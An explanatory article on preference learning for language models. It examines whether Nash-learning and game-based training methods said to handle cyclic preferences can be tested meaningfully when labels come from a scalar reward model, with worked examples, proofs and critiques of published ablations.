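# Testing methods for intransitive preferences when the preference oracle is a scalar reward model

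## Preference oracles, cycles and the methods said to handle them

A preference is intransitive, or cyclic, when it runs in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles matter in artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on comparisons in which a person or a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually turn these comparisons into scores, which always put the responses in an order. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many training methods for preferences that no set of scores can capture. Testing such a method requires a source of comparisons, and in some experiments that source is a model that scores each response, so no cycle among responses can occur. What such a test can still establish depends on how the training works and what exactly the methods are claimed to do.

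### Training on comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it on example answers before using comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the comparison stage with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other begins "Just say you were busy". A labeller picks the first, and the prompt, the winner and the loser become one entry in a preference dataset. Developers collect comparisons because people who could not write a good answer themselves can often recognise the better of two, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject.

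The preference oracle is whatever decides which of two responses is better. It can be a person, a group, a trained model, a language model instructed to judge, or a formula written by a researcher. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes two pieces of behaviour and returns one number for the pair. This is a weaker requirement than one number for each response, and much of the subject depends on that difference.

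Standard practice, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), imposes the stronger requirement. Developers fit a scalar reward model, which gives each response to a prompt one number, so that comparing two responses means comparing two numbers. The link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

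Here r(A) is the reward of response A and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to make the choices in the dataset as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The resulting reward has to reflect many influences, among which Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling screen.

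The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training pushes the policy π towards high reward and charges it for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this step:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is the response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.5 and two responses are equally likely under the reference, a response that scores one point higher becomes about 7.4 times as probable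 as the other. As β shrinks, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, doesn't train a separate reward model, but its derivation starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it still gives every response an implicit score.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three people rank three responses as follows.

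| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

In a group of three people, persons 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The group has no Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response head to head.

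If the oracle is a randomly chosen member of the group, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability two thirds. No reward model can match these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). If the dataset covers the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The outcome is worse if the dataset is missing a pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a dataset that compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The fitted rewards rank A first, B second and C third, so a policy that maximises reward always answers A. Each observed majority of two thirds implies a reward gap of log 2, and the two gaps add up. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although in the actual group A beats C only a third of the time.

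### Disagreement without a cycle

People can disagree sharply without producing a cycle, but the two ideas are easy to confuse because the same papers tend to invoke both. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, and red beats green unanimously. The majority's order is therefore blue, red, green, which contains no cycle and makes blue the Condorcet winner.

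Standard RLHF nevertheless ranks red first. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total number of wins, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Red has seven wins, blue six and green two. The best-fitting rewards imply that red beats blue about 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%. The error comes from the fitting procedure, since the majority's order is transitive and a scalar reward model could have ranked blue first. A new method that returns blue here therefore improves on standard training for a divided group, but its success is not evidence that it can handle cycles.

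Cycles also vary in how much they matter. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, ties aside, a group of responses with no Condorcet winner (a response that beats all the others) must contain a cycle. A group that has a Condorcet winner can also contain a cycle, for example among three of the losing responses, but that cycle has no effect on which response is best.

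### Alignment as a game

To handle cycles, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the scalar score with a pairwise preference model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first one wins, so it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It does not determine what a language model should answer when every answer loses to some other answer, so they use game theory to decide that.

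Two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response to the same prompt, the oracle compares the two responses, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning. The oracle's verdict on two particular responses is a comparison at the response level. The win rate between the two players is a comparison at the policy level, because it averages over prompts and over all the responses that each policy might produce. The aim is to find

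π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

The player picks the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is highest. The game is symmetric between the two players, so the best achievable value of this lowest win rate is exactly one half. A policy that reaches it is a Nash policy, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why randomising helps. A win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, so a player who always makes the same choice scores 0 against the option that beats it. If the player instead chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities u, v and w, which sum to one, the expected score against an opponent who always plays rock is ½u + v, which equals ½ + ½(v − w). This is at least one half only if v ≥ w. Similarly, the player needs w ≥ u against paper and u ≥ v against scissors. All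 three conditions hold only if u, v and w are equal. The Nash policy therefore plays each option one third of the time, and its expected score is one half against every opponent.

The three-person group has the same structure with smaller margins. A policy that always answers A wins only a third of its contests against one that always answers C. The equal mixture of A, B and C wins half of its contests against any policy. A policy's exploitability is how far below one half the best opponent can push its win rate. It is one sixth for "always A", one half for "always rock" and zero for either equal mixture.

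Equal mixtures result from symmetry, which real populations would rarely have. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people, each of whom feels strongly about one pair of responses and is indifferent about the rest. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A reward-maximising policy always chooses a single response, and it switches to a different one when the first type's share rises from just under a third to just over. They consider the mixture a better match for a population with diverse preferences. One could object that a user who asks a question once gets one randomly drawn answer and may not care that the draw was fair, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether that objection is right.

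In practice these methods keep the KL penalty and apply it to both players. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which lies between the unpenalised solution and the reference policy. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore include the penalty in their definition of exploitability, which measures how much an opponent could gain.

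### From dueling bandits to Nash learning

Voting theorists described the randomised solution in the 1960s and now call it a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning approximates it. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same idea through dueling bandits, a problem that Yue and colleagues formalised in 2009. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. Web search was a natural application, since a search engine can mix two rankings of results and record which one the user favours.

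Most early work on the problem assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption and proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. They also point out that if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner. Without a penalty, the game-theoretic solution therefore differs from choosing the best response only when there is no Condorcet winner.

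Munos and colleagues brought the approach to language models in December 2023, calling it Nash learning from human feedback. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and they tested it on text summarisation. In January 2024 Swamy and colleagues introduced self-play preference optimisation, in which a single policy produces several attempts, the oracle compares them in pairs, and each attempt receives a reward equal to its share of wins. They call the Nash policy the minimax winner and test their method on simulated control tasks.

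Many variants followed. Tiapkin and colleagues stabilise self-play by tying each round of training to both the previous round and the reference policy. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the game so that one player answers first and the other responds to that answer, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for policies that reflect the sizes of the groups in a population. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) are other variants.

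### Three claims in one phrase

Swamy and colleagues write that their method "provably handles" intransitive preferences, and other papers in this literature use similar wording. The phrase can mean at least three things.

The claim that a method handles cycles can mean that a preference model can express them and learn them from data. One can test this by training the model on comparisons that contain a known cycle and checking whether it reproduces the cycle on pairs left out of training. This test does not require changing any language model.

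The claim that a method handles cycles can also be about optimisation, meaning that the training algorithm finds the Nash policy when the oracle's preferences are cyclic. This can be tested with an artificial oracle, such as rock-paper-scissors, by checking whether exploitability falls towards zero.

The most ambitious interpretation is that handling cycles makes a model better for its users. This is true only if everything above works in practice and real preferences contain cycles that matter. Whether they do is an empirical question that the three-person example doesn't answer.

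An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. Direct Nash Optimization (2024) is an example. In its theoretical form, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the policy's own output, under a preference function that may contain cycles. Calculating that expectation takes too much computation, so in the practical version an annotator model rates each response separately, and the ratings are used in place of win rates. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's length-adjusted win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also acted as judge, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

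That is a substantial gain, but the ratings for any one prompt form an ordinary ranking, so the training signal contained no cycle for the method to handle. Other parts of the procedure evidently accounted for much of the gain. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues found that scores fell by between 6 and 10 points when they removed the stronger model's answers from the candidates or stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds. They also state that the theory's convergence guarantees do not apply to the practical procedure.

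The first Nash learning experiments also need careful interpretation, even though they used a true pairwise preference model. One version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons on the summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge. Zeng and colleagues quote this figure directly after their argument for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But Munos and colleagues had warned that the two methods were hard to compare fairly because they learned from different preference models, which could differ in quality. They said their purpose was to show that the approach could run on a real language model. Readers cannot tell from the win rate whether cycles contributed to the result.

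## What a scalar oracle rules out and what it leaves open

Unlike the first Nash learning experiments, many later ones take their preferences from a single scalar reward model. These preferences always favour the response with the higher score, so they can't form cycles among responses and there is no need to search for any. For the same reason, Nash learning and reward maximisation have the same best policy when there is no KL penalty. The two methods can still produce different models in such an experiment, but cyclic preferences between responses can't be the cause.

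### One score per response

Suppose the oracle's verdict on two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y beats y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′))

Here F is an increasing function, which in the Bradley-Terry model is the logistic function. One of the two responses has to win, so F(d) + F(−d) = 1 for every difference d, and therefore F(0) = ½. Since F is increasing, y beats y′ more than half the time exactly when r(y) > r(y′). A cycle of any length is therefore impossible, because it would require some response's reward to be greater than itself.

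Let y* be the response with the highest reward, and suppose nothing ties with it. It beats every other response more than half the time, so it is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always answers y* breaks even when its opponent also answers y* and wins more than half the time when its opponent answers anything else. Every other policy therefore loses to it on average, which makes it the only Nash policy. Reward maximisation without a penalty produces the same policy. If several responses share the top reward, any mixture of them is optimal under both methods.

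Swamy and colleagues write that the minimax winner coincides with the reward-maximising policy whenever a reward function explains the preferences, and they credit the observation to earlier work on dueling bandits. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves the equivalence for the Bradley-Terry model as the KL penalty goes to zero.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove the stronger result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a single policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent. This holds because F is increasing, so a response with a higher reward is more likely to win against any given response. Nash algorithms differ largely in the opponent they train against, but with a scalar oracle and no penalty, this choice does not change the target.

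The proof doesn't depend on the logistic curve. It also holds for an oracle that always picks the higher-scoring response, and for one that then flips a fixed share of its verdicts at random, as long as that share is below half. Single noisy verdicts can still form a cycle: with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and logistic comparisons, one verdict on each of the three pairs does so about 13% of the time. These cycles are sampling noise, and they disappear when the experimenter takes the majority of many verdicts on each pair.

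The proof also assumes one reward model. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people each score three responses.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Response C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The scores give the same three rankings as the three-person group in the previous section, so an oracle that picks a person at random for each comparison again produces a cycle. If the oracle first averages the three scores, every response gets 5 and there is no cycle. Whether an experiment with several reward models contains cycles can therefore depend on whether the experimenter combines the verdicts or the scores.

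### When majorities fit a ranking

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if no two responses are exactly tied, a reward function that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. The absence of cycles is sufficient because any set of responses without one has a Condorcet winner. We can give that winner the highest score, remove it, give the winner among the rest the next-highest score, and continue until every response has a score. These scores match the direction of each majority, but not necessarily its size.

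A researcher can check for cycles by looking only at triples of responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three responses.

In a simulation from the same paper, about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produced a cycle. For larger sets, the paper assumes that there are at least three labellers and that each independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The result also holds under the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and those with larger weights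 tend to rank higher. A labeller fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place the same way from the responses that remain. The weights must stay within fixed bounds however large n is, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

The paper concludes that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeller ranks y above y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the two responses' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log λ, so a large population of such labellers has no cycles and a scalar reward model describes it perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because the panel has only three labellers. Their majority on each pair is a noisy estimate of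 the population's, and among hundreds of responses some triple is bound to form a cycle. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population, so the panel's majorities are due only to chance.

The theorem applies directly if the few labellers are the only people whose preferences count. But Nash learning usually defines P(y beats y′) as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cycles in that quantity.

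### Cycles below the best response

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example of a harmless cycle, one that lies below a Condorcet winner. The example has four responses, here labelled W, X, Y and Z. Each cell gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
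| X | 47% | 50% | 51% | 46% |
| Y | 48% | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| Z | 49% | 54% | 49% | 50% |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so no reward function can match all the majorities. But W beats all three, so the unpenalised Nash policy always answers W. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair also ranks W first, because W has the highest average win rate. It ranks Z, Y and X next, in that order, which contradicts the majorities for X over Y and Y over Z. A researcher who used this table as an oracle could correctly report intransitive preferences, but standard reward maximisation would still choose W.

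However, the cycle can matter during training. The best reply to an opponent that always answers X is Z, which wins 54% of the time, while W wins 53%. A method that trained against this fixed opponent would settle on Z, even though Z loses to both W and Y. This couldn't happen under a scalar oracle, because the top response is the best reply to every response. A KL penalty also gives the lower cycle some influence, because the penalised policy keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can produce.

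The paper proves that, ties aside, an unpenalised Nash policy only gives responses from the top group, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. If the group has one member, that response is the Condorcet winner. If it has three, they form a cycle and the Nash policy uses all of them. Larger groups can include responses that the Nash policy never gives. An experiment meant to show the value of handling cycles therefore needs a cycle in the top group and policies that can produce those responses.

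### How the KL penalty separates the two methods

Language model developers rarely train without a KL penalty, and with the penalty the two methods have different targets even if the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward-maximising policy, as before, is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. To find the Nash policy, hold the opponent fixed at some policy π′. The player then maximises its average win rate P(y beats π′) minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference. The opponent's penalty is a constant that the player cannot influence. This is the reward maximisation problem again with a win rate in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy π*, which gives

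π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π*)/β)

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and note that Nash-MD and several of its successors all target it. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves the equation numerically, for example by starting from a guess and substituting repeatedly.

In this example, three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy produces each a third of the time, and comparisons are logistic. The table shows the two solutions for β = 0.5 and two others for comparison.

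| Training objective | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Nash policy, β = 0.5 | 47.7% | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Win rate against the reference policy, β = 0.5 | 47.5% | 31.6% | 21.0% |
| Reward, β = 2.5 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |

The first two rows differ greatly, even though the preferences contain no cycle. The third row replaces the game with a fixed opponent, the reference policy, and the result barely changes. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from replacing rewards with win rates rather than from the equilibrium. The last row shows that ordinary reward maximisation with a penalty five times as large gives nearly the same policy as Nash learning.

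The logistic function's slope is never more than one quarter, so a reward difference of d becomes a win-rate difference of at most d/4. At the same β, the Nash policy therefore stays much closer to the reference than the standard RLHF policy does. Zhang and Ranganath place both methods in one family, which maximises the average of an increasing function of the preference probability. For standard RLHF that function is the log-odds, which can grow without limit, while Nash learning uses the probability itself, which stays between zero and one.

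Which policy comes out ahead depends on whether the evaluator counts the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy in the first row beats the Nash policy head-to-head about 62% of the time under the same oracle, but its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.66, against 0.05 for the Nash policy. With the penalty, the Nash policy leads by about 68% to 32%. Using the same β therefore does not regularise the two policies equally, and a gap in either direction can arise without any cycle. The two solutions converge as β falls, and at β = 0.05 the Nash policy gives the best response about 99% of the time.

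The bounded payoff can be useful in its own right. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the first response 10 instead of 2. With β at 0.5, reward maximisation gives that response more than 99.9999% of the time. The Nash policy gives it about 58% of the time, because a response can't do better than win every contest. Limiting the damage from inflated scores in this way may well produce a better model. But the advantage comes from compressing the scores, and a developer could get much of it by compressing rewards before ordinary training.

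Imperfect optimisation can also produce a gap. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two public preference datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A trained judge model relabelled the preferences and later measured the win rates, so the experimenters knew the true oracle. Every run used the starting model as a fixed opponent, so no run involved a game. On the OpenAssistant data with β = 0.01 and a Bradley-Terry reward model, the log-odds version, which is standard RLHF, beat the starting model 64.0% of the time. The version that uses plain probabilities, as Nash learning does, beat it 52.0% of the time. When the true judge supplied the training signal instead, the order reversed, with win rates of 44.3% for the log-odds version and 66.7% for the plain-probability version.

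Neither version was consistently ahead across all their settings. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of function, the value of β or the source of the preference estimates did. Standard RLHF did 20 points worse with the true oracle, which is hard to explain unless the optimisation itself went badly. Differences of this size between two single runs are therefore weak evidence about their objectives.

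### Circles between policies

The equivalence proof compares single responses and assumes that a policy can always give the best one. If policies are more limited than that, a scalar oracle can produce a cycle at the policy level. Munos and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of nontransitive dice, a set of dice in which each one tends to roll higher than the next, all the way round in a circle. Imagine nine responses with rewards from 1 to 9 and three policies that each choose at random among three of them:

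- Policy 1 uses the responses with rewards 2, 4 and 9.
- Policy 2 uses the responses with rewards 1, 6 and 8.
- Policy 3 uses the responses with rewards 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose the response with the higher reward always wins. Policy 1 then wins five of its nine equally likely pairings with policy 2. Its response with reward 9 wins all three of its pairings, and its responses with rewards 2 and 4 each beat only the response with reward 1. Policy 2 also wins five of nine pairings against policy 3, and policy 3 wins five of nine against policy 1. Preferences between the policies are therefore cyclic, even though the rewards put the nine responses in a clear order.

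The three policies still beat each other in a circle when comparisons are logistic, but by smaller margins. Policy 1 beats policy 2 about 50.3% of the time, and the other two win rates are both about 53.0%. All three policies have an average reward of 5, so maximising average reward over these three does not favour any of them.

The effect depends on the curvature of F. If the chance of winning rose linearly with the reward difference, a policy's win rate would depend only on the two policies' average rewards, and no cycle could form. The logistic curve is nearly linear for small differences, so shrinking the rewards can remove the cycle. For example, if all nine rewards are divided by ten, policy 1 wins slightly less than half its contests against policy 2, so policy 2 beats both of the others.

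If policies can use any response, one that always gives the reward-9 response beats policies 1, 2 and 3 about 83%, 89% and 95% of the time under logistic comparisons. The three old policies still form a cycle, but the new one is both the Nash policy and the reward-maximising policy.

Such a cycle can also arise without random choice, because a policy's win rate averages over prompts. The columns of the earlier table of people's scores can be read as three prompts, and the rows as three models that each give one fixed answer per prompt. Each model then beats the next on two of the three prompts, and the third beats the first in the same way. With logistic comparisons, each of these win rates is 52.7%. A table of win rates between models can therefore contain a cycle even when a scalar reward model judged every contest, so the cycle isn't evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences between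 answers. A model that gave the best of the three answers to each prompt would beat all three models.

Policy restrictions can also lead the two methods to different policies without producing a cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9, and a policy that uses the best response must use the worst one twice as often. The policy can give the middle response every time, for an average reward of 0.69, or give the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third, for an average of 0.73. Reward maximisation therefore selects the mixture. But the middle response beats the mixture with probability 50/99, so it is the Nash policy. The mixture has the higher average because of its occasional excellent answers, while a win rate counts a narrow victory almost as much as a large one. Munos and colleagues point out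 that a KL penalty can work as a soft version of such a restriction.

Real language models are restricted in all these ways: they have a limited number of parameters, developers stop training early, and the KL penalty holds them near a reference model. A scalar oracle therefore does not necessarily make Nash learning pointless in practice. A researcher could reasonably argue that cycles between policies gave a Nash method a problem to solve, but would need evidence, such as a table of win rates between checkpoints that shows a cycle larger than the sampling error. Such a cycle would reflect the limits of the trained models, and a more capable model could escape it by giving better answers, whereas a cycle in people's preferences among the best available answers would remain however capable the model became.

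### Transitive preferences that are not additive

Papers on Nash learning often present intransitivity as the main reason to give up the Bradley-Terry model. Tiapkin and colleagues, for example, object that the model imposes transitivity on judgements that may lack it. The model also imposes a stronger condition, that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so under the model A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. If the true figure is 65%, the preferences are still transitive, but no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can match them. A pairwise preference model can, so it may predict people's choices better even when the data contain no cycle.

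The mismatch can also put the wrong response first, as it did with the three colours in the previous section. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies the Elo rating from chess, which uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. It describes games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. The correct order is 1, 2, 3. But if all pairs play equally often, the fitted ratings put player 2 first and predict that player 2 beats player 1 about 61% of the time, when the true figure is 45%.

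Munos and colleagues show that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate over the data, even when this means getting individual match-ups wrong. This explains both errors. Player 2 averages 70% and player 1 averages 55%, so the fit ranks player 2 first. The averages depend on who plays whom, and if nearly all the games were between players 1 and 2, the fit would rank player 1 first. Munos and colleagues also prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the fitted rewards depend on which policy generated the responses. Nash learning with an accurate pairwise model would choose player 1 here, but, as with the colours, that success would not involve a cycle.

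As an alternative to Elo, Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, u and v, and set the chance that player i beats player j to σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ). When the game is transitive, this equals σ(vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where s = u/v works as an ordinary rating and v controls how decisive a player's games are. The model predicted results in real games, including chess and StarCraft II, significantly better than Elo did. But the same formula can also describe rock-paper-scissors, so a better fit alone doesn't show whether the data were cyclic. To find out, one can plot each player's fitted values as the point (u, v). The game is cyclic if the origin lies inside the convex hull of the points and transitive if it lies outside.

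Some transitive preferences do not fit any function F of a difference in rewards. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give an example with four cars that buyers compare on fuel economy and comfort. If one car travels at least ten kilometres further per litre, buyers always choose it, and otherwise they usually choose the more comfortable one. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more strongly than they prefer car 3 to car 4 (6/8 against 5/8). If each car had a single score, they would also have to prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as strongly as car 2 to car 4. The actual figures are 7/8 and 8/8, because the fuel rule decides the second comparison. The cars still have a clear order from 1 to 4. Shah and colleagues prove that for any set of four or more items, some preferences of this kind differ by at least a fixed amount from every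 single-score model, so more data would not help.

The cars satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if one item ranks above another, it does at least as well against every third item. This guarantees that the order of average win rates matches the true order, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks the cars correctly and only gets the probabilities wrong. The three players break the condition because player 1 ranks above player 2 but does worse against player 3, which is why the fitted ranking could fail. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study of human choices that rejected every single-score formula it tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". If that pattern holds for language model responses, pairwise models would often predict better than reward models even where there are no cycles.

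Zhang and Ranganath's accuracy figures are easy to misread for this reason. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, their pairwise model reached 85.2% accuracy and their Bradley-Terry reward model 81.4%. On the OpenAssistant data, where the original annotators had ranked all the responses to a prompt together, the reward model reached 82.8% and the pairwise model 80.5%. The pairwise model's lead on the first dataset could reflect cycles, transitive preferences that aren't additive, or the fact that a pairwise judge had produced the labels. Telling these apart would require comparing all three pairs in many triples of responses and counting how many triples are reliably circular.

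## Fine-tuning studies that used scalar reward models as the oracle

Several fine-tuning studies present a method as a remedy for cyclic preferences, then train it on labels from models that score each response. Some of the gains are substantial, and the methods may well be worth using. But labels from a single scorer always fit a ranking, so the gains must come from something other than handling cycles among responses. In most cases, the studies' own ablations (experiments that vary one component at a time) suggest what that was.

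### A game with many players

The clearest example comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. They argue that methods built on the Bradley-Terry model struggle with preferences that are non-transitive or differ between people. They also think earlier Nash methods solve only part of the problem, because a policy that trains against one opponent at a time tends to oscillate and explore narrowly. In their method, MNPO, each policy competes against a whole population of opponents. The theoretical version updates each policy by the rule

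π_new(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities of y) × exp(η × average win rate of y against the opponents)

where η sets the size of the step. If all players share one oracle, the average of the policies over T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds with its own earlier checkpoints as opponents, using prompts from a dataset of about 60,000 examples. They took the preference labels from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, to avoid the cost of human annotation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then judged the trained models on three benchmarks. Two of these report the percentage of comparisons won against reference answers, and one of the two, AlpacaEval, corrects for length. The third gives a score out of ten.

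| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SPPO and INPO are earlier game-based methods that train a model against its own outputs. MNPO leads on all three benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its "ability to accommodate diverse preferences and non-transitive relationships".

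### Where the gains could have come from

The training labels contained no intransitive preferences, because ArmoRM's scores ranked the responses to each prompt. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the equivalent result for Nash learning in general: if the preference model is a difference between two rewards, fitting it is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model in standard RLHF. GPT-5-mini's own preferences may contain cycles, since language model judges are "routinely intransitive" according to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. But MNPO never trained on those preferences, so it could not learn those cycles.

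The other methods' scores also fit the explanation poorly. SPPO, INPO and MNPO are claimed to handle intransitive preferences, while DPO and SimPO are not. If that ability produced the gains, the first three should do better as a group. But SPPO scored lowest on Arena-Hard, about a point below the model it started from, and MNPO's score was further from SPPO's than from either DPO's or SimPO's.

A better explanation, based on an ablation by Wu and colleagues, is that adding opponents is a form of regularisation, which can help with any kind of preferences. The AlpacaEval score was 53.32 with one player (and so no opponent), 54.34 with two, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four, although every opponent was an old checkpoint. The practical loss measures how far the new policy has raised the winner's probability, relative to the loser's, compared with a weighted average of the checkpoints. Adding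 checkpoints therefore changes what the policy stays close to.

Wu and colleagues also show that INPO is a three-player special case of their own loss. INPO and the main version of MNPO therefore have the same number of players, so the 1.18-point difference between them on AlpacaEval must come from chance or from details such as the choice and weighting of the checkpoints or the tuning of the runs. Tuning could plausibly explain it, because Wu and colleagues searched over six possible checkpoint weights at each of two time steps and over five values of η for MNPO, but used the settings from the original paper for INPO.

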